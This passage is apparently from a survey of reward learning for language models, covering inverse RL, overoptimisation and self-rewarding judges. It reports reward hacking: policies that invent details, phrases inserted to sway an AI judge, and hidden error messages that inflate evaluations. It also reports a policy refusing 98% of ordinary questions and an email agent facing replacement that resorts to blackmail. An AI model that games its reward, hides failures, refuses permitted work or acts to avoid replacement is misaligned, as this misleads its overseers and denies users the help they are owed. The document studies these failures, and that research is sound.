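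For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own classifier, and both shared one policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Copying only | 79.0% |
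| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then DPO with the demonstrations preferred | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED works best as a supplement to copying. The method in the third row uses two of PARED's own features, helpfulness and harmlessness as Gemma scores them, yet it makes the copied model worse. Learning how the demonstrations combined these qualities helped, apparently because matching the demonstrations required something other than more of both.

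The advantage doesn't carry over to every model. In the same test with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy, copying followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, while copying followed by the plain average of the two scores won 75.9%. With only 500 demonstrations for the Qwen model, PARED after copying reached 65.5%, compared with 57.9% for copying alone.

In another test, classifiers of the same design were better at recognising demonstrations than at ranking responses. They scored an expert answer above one from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when they chose the best of 16 gpt-oss answers to a prompt, their pick beat one chosen at random in only 58% of decided comparisons. The 16 answers were often very similar, which probably explains part of the gap.

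The study's clearest result came when Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifiers once, froze them, and used them as the reward for training the copied model. The classifiers gave positive weight to length, and the copied model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifiers scored its responses above real demonstrations in about 92% of pairings, but its win rate against the original model was only 58.1%. When the software kept refitting the classifiers on recent responses, the average stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%.

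Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with 83.7% for a frozen reward and 84.6% for a refitted one. Refitting is therefore most useful against shortcuts that developers haven't spotted. It corrects the reward only by comparing the policy's latest text with the demonstrations, so it depends on demonstrations that are fixed and come from outside the model. As the policy's text comes to resemble the demonstrations, the classifier has fewer differences to learn from.

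All of this evidence comes from model-written demonstrations and a single automated judge. Part of the measured gain may come from the judge favoring certain styles.

### The claim that a pretrained model contains a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that developers don't need to fit a reward, because any model that has learned to predict the next token already contains one. They call it the endogenous reward.

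To choose a token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for each candidate, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities. The best policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same form, with a value Q(s, a) in place of each logit. Q(s, a) is the reward for adding token a to text s, plus the most that the rest of the response can earn, including a bonus for randomness. Li and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q.

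They support this with a proof. If the maximum-entropy IRL problem is written in terms of Q instead of r, the quantity to maximise over the demonstrations becomes a sum over their tokens of

Q(s, a) − log Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum inside the logarithm runs over all possible next tokens a′. This is the log-probability of the demonstrated token. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so its logits also solve the IRL problem.

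The logarithm of the sum is the value of the text so far, V(s). Because Q includes future rewards, subtracting the value of the next state leaves the reward for a single token:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the same reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding this up over a whole response makes almost all the values cancel, because the V(s′) that one token subtracts is the V(s) that the next token adds. Only the value at the start and the value after the last token remain, and the latter is zero because nothing follows. The total is

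r(x, y) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

For example, suppose the logits for the first token are 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", so V(x) is log(exp(2) + exp(1)), or 2.31. After "Yes", the logits are 3 for a full stop and 0 for an exclamation mark, which gives a value of 3.05. The reward is 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 for "Yes" and 3 − 0 = 3 for the full stop, or 1.95 in total. The response "Yes." has a log-probability of −0.36, and adding V(x) also gives 1.95.

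Li and colleagues derive the same identity. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. The rewards of single tokens are less meaningful. Adding 5 to both logits after "Yes" changes no probability, but it moves 5 points of reward from "Yes" to the full stop. This is an example of the general ambiguity of inferred rewards.

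Any set of probabilities is the maximum-entropy solution for some reward, namely its own logarithm, so the derivation doesn't show that a pretrained model has a goal. A loaded die that shows six half the time fits a reward of log 0.5 for a six and less for the other faces. Treating the endogenous reward as a measure of quality assumes that the people who wrote the training text were approximately maximising quality. That may be true of carefully chosen demonstrations, but it is much less plausible for a large collection of web pages, where common mistakes are also probable text.

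### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, using the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model in their comparison and 64.6% for the best of three methods that prompted the same Qwen model to act as a judge. On the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing and far below the best of the newer trained reward models. The Qwen model had also been instruction-tuned, so the test does not isolate what pretraining contributes.

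A developer can change what the reward favours by rewriting the prompt, without collecting data or retraining. The reward matched 76.9% of the choices in an academic dataset when the prompt described academic preferences, but only 30.4% when the prompt was about entertainment.

A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B served as the reward for training another copy with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and accuracy on one of them, Minerva, rose from 12.1% to 22.8%.

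The experiments do not use the exact formula, however. In the maths training, each token's reward counts 5% less than the previous token's, so the 100th token has 0.6% of the weight of the first. With this discount, the values V no longer cancel, and a long solution's final answer hardly affects its reward. The gain is therefore hard to attribute to better recognition of correct answers. In the paper's sample problem, the untrained model drifts into Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Having fewer such failures could account for much of the improvement.

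The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect gains. Its upper bound on how far a policy can fall short of the experts grows with the square of the response length for copying, but only in proportion to the length for reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. A lower upper bound doesn't prove that a policy is better, and the analysis cited in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues casts doubt on the squared bound.

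### Repeated rounds

According to Li and colleagues, developers gain nothing by extracting a new reward from the improved model and training again, even if the first round of training on the endogenous reward helped. The improved policy is already optimal for the first reward, and it is also optimal for the reward extracted from it.

Their argument assumes that the first round finds the true optimum with no penalty for straying from the reference model. Without a penalty, that optimum is simply the most probable response to each prompt. With a KL penalty of strength β and no discounting, putting the endogenous reward into the formula for π⋆ gives

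π⋆(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

so that training raises every probability to a power and rescales. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and β is 1. After one round the first answer has 69%. If developers then take both the reward and the reference from the new model, a second round raises it to 84% and a third to 96%.

Further rounds can therefore only make the policy more certain, without changing how it ranks the answers. If the 40% answer was the correct one, three rounds reduce its probability to 4%, while the reward keeps rising. Training with log-probability as the reward improves the model only if its most probable answer is right more often than an answer sampled from it.

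Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, therefore object that the signal measures how likely a solution is, not whether its logic is sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that fits its learned patterns. They suggest adding occasional feedback from people or a rule-based checker, which could raise the score of an answer the model considers unlikely.

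## What the data leave undetermined, and what optimisation does with it

Even unlimited comparisons and demonstrations never single out one reward function. Some of the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same policy, so the choice among them doesn't matter. Others match on everything the annotators saw but differ on new cases. A reward function learned from limited data also contains outright errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find the ones that raise the score.

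### Differences that leave the policy unchanged

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the predicted choices or the trained policy, because both depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt. The constant matters only when somebody compares scores across prompts, for example to make a chatbot decline to answer when the score is below a set minimum.

Comparisons determine the size of the differences in score between responses only because people are inconsistent. If annotators always chose the better response, their choices would reveal the order of the responses but not how far apart their scores were. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy Bradley–Terry choices carry more information than perfect ones. The size of the differences matters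 under a KL penalty, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Behaviour also leaves open how the reward is spread over the steps of a task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied additions to the reward of the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later reward. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to final states. Suppose a correct answer to 17 × 24 earns 1 point at the end, γ is 1, and Φ is 0.5 for any unfinished text that contains the correct intermediate result 17 × 20 = 340, and 0 otherwise. Writing 340 then earns 0.5 immediately, and the reward at the end is 0.5 lower. The total is still 1 for a correct solution and 0 for one that reaches 340 but ends in a wrong answer.

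This shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Ng and his coauthors also prove that, apart from rescaling, any other addition can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for each correct intermediate result, with no later deduction, would favour solutions that state 340 over and over.

### When a new environment breaks the tie

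Shaping is one of two changes to a reward function that a noisily rational expert's behaviour cannot rule out, according to Skalse and colleagues. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average constant. This second change doesn't arise in plain text generation, where each token leads to exactly one next state, but it does for agents that act on the world.

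Suppose an agent can restart a faulty server or leave it alone for a reward of 0.3. Restarting works half the time. One reward function gives 1 for a successful restart and 0 for a failed one, and another reverses these rewards. A restart is worth 0.5 on average under both, so an expert would restart the server under either. After an upgrade, restarts work 90% of the time. A restart is now worth 0.9 on average under the first function and 0.1 under the second, so a policy that is optimal for the second leaves the server broken.

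Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the training environment and a new one, then for any average value, there is a reward function that fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

Comparisons can settle this case, since an annotator who sees a successful restart next to a failed one will say which is better. But comparisons provide no information about events that cannot happen in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments, because most types of data from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways.

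### Values or mistakes

All these results assume that the learning algorithm has the right model of how people choose. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

An annotator who always picks the apology over the blunt reply may value apologies and choose well. The choices fit equally well if the annotator values bluntness but reliably picks the worse option, or values nothing and picks apologies from habit. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the annotator in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because the same three explanations can fit the new behaviour too.

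Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, and the two programs are almost equally long. The explanation from habit is shorter than a realistic account of human biases because it only has to list the behaviour. The argument depends on a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough one could make any explanation short.

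They conclude that reward learning needs assumptions about human error that no observation can supply. Bradley–Terry fitting assumes that people pick what they value more, apart from random errors. That assumption is safe for the apology but much less so for length. Annotators choose longer responses more often, perhaps because they value detail or perhaps because they mistake length for effort. A reward model should reward length in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices alone do not show which case applies.

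### What evaluators cannot see

People also misjudge responses because they see only part of what a model did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only between the ball and the camera.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the problem using the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error 0, and a hidden failure −1, because the user doesn't know to fix it. An evaluator who sees a clean log and thinks it 80% likely that the installation worked will value that log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so prefer the hidden failure to the visible one. An evaluator who thinks it 40% likely will value the log at −0.2 and prefer the visible failure. Which failure is preferred therefore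 depends on how optimistically people interpret missing information.

With enough comparisons, standard training maximises how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any resulting policy that is worse than the best one must be overestimated more than the best one or underestimated less. This is because training maximised how good the policy looks, so it looks at least as good as the best one despite being worse. They call greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call reduced underestimation overjustification when the policy gives up real value to achieve it, for example by filling the log with needless detail to demonstrate progress. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

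In February 2025, Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposed interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. In one example, the evaluator misses a security flaw in some code. If the evaluator rates the code 2, standard reward learning assigns the flawed code a value of 2. Developers who know that the evaluator saw only valid code can conclude instead that validity is worth 2. The feedback then doesn't determine the value of the flaw, which could even be positive.

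A second piece of code resolves the ambiguity. It is also valid and has the same flaw, but this time the evaluator notices the flaw and gives the code −3. The flaw must be worth −5, so the first piece is really worth −3 as well. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature lists that evaluators believed they were judging.

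This method needs a description of what evaluators believe, and somebody has to know that the evaluators missed the first flaw. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model of beliefs to replace the exact one. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but report no experiments. If those features also omit the flaw, the correction fails to account for it.

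### How optimisation finds a rare error

Even an evaluator who sees everything judges only a sample of responses, and a reward model can be badly wrong about a response that almost never appears in that sample. Suppose all ordinary answers to a prompt have a true value of 0.6, and the reward model scores them 0.6. One odd answer has a true value of 0 but scores 1.0, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001. An annotator comparing pairs of the reference model's answers would see it about once in 500 comparisons. The reward model's average error is 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.001, so it looks very accurate.

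The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), so the odds of the odd answer against all the ordinary ones are

(0.001 / 0.999) · exp(0.4/β)

At β = 0.1 the exponential is about 55, and at β = 0.05 it is about 2,981.

| Policy | Probability of the odd answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
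| β = 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.05 | 74.9% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.03 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Anyone watching only the score would see steady progress. The change is also abrupt, with the odd answer overtaking the others when β falls below 0.4 / log(999), or about 0.058. Rarity gives only weak protection because it enters through a logarithm. Making the odd answer a thousand times less likely would lower the threshold only to about 0.029.

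Only some of the reward model's errors have this effect. If it underrated a rare good answer by the same amount, the average error would be just as small, but the policy would merely fail to learn that answer.

Optimisation can favour bad answers even when reward scores correlate well with quality on ordinary text. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst and has a probability of 2%. Strong optimisation concentrates probability on that third answer.

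### Low error without low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) turns this mechanism into a theorem about regret, which measures how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. The version for RLHF treats a whole response as a single action and has the following conditions:

1. The reference model gives every response a probability above zero.
2. For every prompt, at least one response has a low true reward and a sufficiently small probability under the reference model.
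3. The reward model learns from comparisons between responses that the reference model wrote, and its predicted choice probabilities are accurate on such pairs to within a fixed tolerance.

Under these conditions, some reward model meets the tolerance, but a policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty can have regret above a chosen level. This holds for any distribution of prompts.

The penalty fails to prevent this because the error on a rare response can be large. At β = 0.1, the odd answer in the worked case reached a probability of only 5%. If the reward model scored it 2.0 instead of 1.0, the average error would still be 0.002, but the answer's probability would exceed 99.9%.

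The second condition is easy to meet. A language model assigns tiny probabilities to an enormous number of responses, many of them bad. The paper's example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model that has learned to penalise harmful answers may never have seen one in this style, and could score it highly with almost no increase in average error.

The paper also proves that if the training data give every possible response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the largest error allowed shrinks with the probability of the rarest response, so no realistic amount of data would make the error small enough.

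These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the accuracy test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often generalise better than the worst case. The paper calls its findings weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. Developers cannot certify a reward model for optimisation by its accuracy on the reference model's responses, so they have to measure what happens when a policy trains against it.

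### Overoptimisation in experiments

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurement of what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward. They used one reward model, the gold model, in place of true human preferences and optimised policies against a second, the proxy. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts, the proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

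Policies trained with DPO deteriorate in a similar way when they move far from the reference model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with recent models. It trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies built from the same two model families, and used the average of two Skywork reward models as the gold score. Both proxies were about 80% accurate on held-out comparisons. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no counterpart in the gold score.

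The gold score levelled off and hardly fell, a milder pattern than Gao and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370, so most of the later increase in the proxy's score brought no improvement in the gold score.

A flat average can hide large changes on particular kinds of question. Wang and colleagues also asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The Llama proxy favoured responses that explained how to look something up. The Llama policy trained against it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Such questions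 were rare in the training prompts, so they had little effect on the average.

Neither proxy penalised agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave it extra reward, so training did not increase it. This fits the worked case, in which an error grows only if it raises a response's score above the alternatives.

### What the remedies achieve

The KL penalty limits how much any error in the reward can change the policy. In an exploratory run with a β of 0.001, a fifth of the usual strength, Wang and colleagues found that the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. With β at 0.01 or 0.05, it fell by at most 0.007. But the penalty limits improvements in the same way. If the rare answer in the worked case were truly worth 1.0, β = 0.2 would still hold it to the same 0.7%.

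Better reward models reduce the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues used proxy reward models to select the best of 64 responses and measured how much of the gain in the proxy's score was absent from the gold score. The share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The first fourfold increase in data therefore reduced the share by 17 percentage points, and the second by 8.

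An ensemble combines several reward models, often by taking the lowest of their scores. In the worked case, if a second model scored the odd answer 0, that answer would lose its whole advantage. An ensemble helps only if its models make different mistakes. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found that an ensemble of three raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test set from 73.4% to 76.8%. Their own method, which trains a single reward model to score answers while preserving its ability to generate text, reached 79.8% with less computation.

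In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, higher accuracy did not carry over to training. They trained a policy on the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, and it did worse than a policy trained with no remedy. Both proxies had learned from the same comparisons and neither could check facts, so they may have shared the errors that mattered. The result comes from one pair of small models and two runs, which is too little evidence to reject ensembles in general.

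The same study tested fresh labels in the form of audits. During training, the software replaced the proxy score of some responses with the gold score, and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues adjusted the fine so that its expected size stayed the same when audits became more frequent. Two Gemma models then compared the final Qwen policy's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning:

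| Remedy | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |
| Audit of 2% of responses, fine multiplied by 50 | 67.2% |
| Audit of 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Audit of 20%, fine multiplied by 5 | 71.4% |
| Audit wherever the proxies disagree strongly, fine multiplied by 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Wang and colleagues attributed part of the difference to instability, because a few huge fines dominated the weight updates. Auditing the responses on which the proxies disagreed gave the best result, but its lead over random audits of 5% of responses was within the margin of error. The share of responses it audited also rose from 5% to 8.2% during training. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered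 an audit. This excess was statistically uncertain but, if real, would be an early sign of the policy adapting to the rule.

Audits on this scale are affordable when a reward model does the scoring. Each run generated about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20% of them required about 61,000 gold scores. Human labels would cost far more, and developers usually collect them in batches between rounds of training.

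Updating the reward model may help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict the numerical scores of a stronger expert model. Each update made the proxy match the expert again, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was harder to overoptimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less.

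New labels correct only the errors that the labeller can detect. In the installation example, another evaluator who sees the same clean log and is equally optimistic will also value the hidden failure at 0.6, so asking more such evaluators will not correct the error.

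## The model as judge of its own answers

Developers have tried to reduce the need for human labels by replacing the human evaluator with a language model that writes a verdict on each answer. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained judges its own answers.

### Feedback from written principles

The forerunner of this approach is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels about harm with a short list of written principles. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer using the principles, and rewrote it. Developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. They also used AI feedback to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. One motive was to let developers change the objective by editing the list instead of collecting new labels. Another was openness, because anyone can read the principles.

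The reward model in this procedure was separate from the policy and stayed frozen during reinforcement learning.

### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used no separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgements, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model had written these judgements, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had.

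The model then went through rounds of the following steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy receives a judging prompt and scores each answer three times, and the software averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair. If all the averages are equal, the software discards the prompt.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

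Under the judging prompt, an answer earns one point for each of five qualities: relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Suppose the policy drafts four apologies to a professor, with average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.7. DPO raises the probability of the first draft relative to the last and doesn't use the middle two.

The pairs contain no examples of judging, but the judge and the writer share weights, so DPO also changes the judge used in the next round. The judge's agreement with human rankings also depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Before any training on judging, the model agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with one that described the five scores as quality levels.

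### Results over two rounds

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of prompts, and scored the model on MT-Bench.

| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
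| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Answers more than doubled in length, and automated judges tend to prefer long answers, so some of the rise in win rate may come from length alone. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one, and their preferences moved in the same direction as GPT-4's. The model did not improve on tests with fixed answers. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions.

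The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by three percentage points over the two rounds. Earlier training on 1,630 examples that matched human rankings had raised it by more than 13 points. These figures come from answers that people wrote, but during training the judge ranks the model's own answers.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge. The policy judges each of its answers 11 times, giving a score each time. The software picks the answer whose scores vary most, and the policy then compares pairs of judgements of that answer and decides which applies the scoring rules better. DPO trains the policy to prefer the better judgements as well as the better answers.

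The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After initial training on human-ranked judging examples, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 25.5%. Four rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 35.5%, while four rounds that also included the meta-judge raised it to 39.4%, so most of the gain came from ordinary self-rewarding.

The meta-judge soon became unreliable. In the first round it chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, and in the second round 98% of the time. When two judgements gave the same score, the rate at which it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings increased at first, but the increase did not last.

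When most answers score close to the maximum of 5, the judge can no longer separate good answers from very good ones. Without this limit, a uniform rise in scores would be harmless, because the pairs depend only on which answer scores higher.

### Why the pairs teach less each round

Gains can also fade because the model's answers become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the quality of the chosen and rejected answers over four rounds, using GPT-4o-mini as an independent scorer. The gap in quality shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Training had improved the worst answers along with the best and made the answers less varied.

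For a single pair, DPO changes the weights in the direction

β · (1 − σ(Δ)) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

where Δ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The first gradient is the weight change that would make the chosen answer more probable, and the second is the change that would do the same for the rejected answer. If the answers are close paraphrases, the two changes are nearly identical and cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers.

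A narrow quality gap between answers should also produce more wrong labels. If the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, it picks the better answer 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 56% of the time when the gap is a ninth of that. As the gap narrows, the updates become smaller and their direction less reliable.

The remedy uses earlier and later versions of the model. The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the initial model, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these outscores the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

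With Llama 3.1 8B, the new method won 29.4% of comparisons with the baseline model, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The win rates after a correction for length, each from the method's best round, were:

| Model | Before | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
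| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The improvement is large for the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is the closest in size to what a laboratory would deploy. Most of the improvement comes from the old rejected answers. With those alone, the 8B Llama model reached 25.7% after four rounds, which suggests that ordinary self-rewarding had stopped well short of the improvement possible with the same judge.

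### How judges err

Pan and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the known weaknesses of AI feedback. When all the candidates come from one model, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, self-preference matters only if the judge favours the most typical ones. Training would then mainly strengthen the model's existing habits. The temporal method may be more exposed to self-preference, because the current model scores its own answers alongside older ones.

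Length is easier to measure and correct. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* corrects for it by treating answers with similar scores as equally good. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5, the worst scores 3, and the tolerance is 40% of the range. The software then chooses the shortest answer that scores at least 4.2 and rejects the longest that scores at most 3.8. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,003 characters with this rule and 2,212 without it.

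A policy can also learn to exploit its judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba trained a model to predict how software would respond to an agent, such as what a terminal would print after a command. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. The policy learned to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

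The team made three changes. For some of the data, a program now checked whether the prediction was correct. The judge's instructions required an exact match wherever the software's response was predictable, so praise earned no reward in those cases. The training software passed only the prediction to the judge, without the policy's reasoning.

The program's check was probably not enough by itself to remove the reward for phrases that swayed the judge. The judge's total ran from 5 to 25, the program gave 0 or 25, and the team combined the two in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a phrase that raised all five of the judge's scores by one point would add 4.5 to the reward. Failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5, so the reward would still rise by 2.

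### Self-judgement at laboratories

DeepSeek's V4 series combines self-judgement on tasks that are hard to verify with a small set of human annotations. The company's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a related method to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. DeepSeek trains a verifier to find faults in proofs, and rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the faults the verifier reports are real. As proofs get harder, DeepSeek spends more computation on verification to label them without human annotation.

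*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on safety training by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of good behaviour, adapted largely from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The model wrote 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas, together with criteria for judging the answers. It then wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in view. For each prompt, it picked the answer that best met the criteria from among those that met every section of the specification. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these picks.

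The training used only single-turn conversations, but behaviour also improved in tests where the model acts as an agent. In one set of tests, an email agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak secrets or cause a death. The rate of such actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, with no loss of performance on harmless tasks.

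Zhang and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplied its score on the criteria by its score on the specification. This worked nearly as well on AgentHarm, at 14.9. When the reward was the specification score alone, harm rose to 26.7, above the untrained model's level. The specification may have been too easy to satisfy. In a pilot on simpler prompts, every answer the model wrote with the specification in view passed the model's own check. If every answer also earned the reward in training, that would explain a lack of improvement, but not the increase in harm.

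The result is strong evidence that a model can use general principles to improve its own behaviour. People supplied those principles, and the model could not edit them. The experiment used a single pass through the data, so it doesn't show what repeated rounds would do. A rival dataset with supervision from stronger models lowered the email agent's rate only to 27.2%, but that dataset had about 1,900 examples, so the comparison is uneven.

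Other recent systems differ mainly in how much outside evidence they still use. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model for reasoning about sound compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and each earns a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins. This supplements a reward for the correct final answer. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes and evaluates research reports, and its evaluations are the main reward. The evaluator earns a separate reward for choosing criteria that lead to consistent reports. This is a weaker safeguard than an answer key because reports can be consistently wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar translation system in which one model alternates between translating and scoring.

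### Is judging easier than answering?

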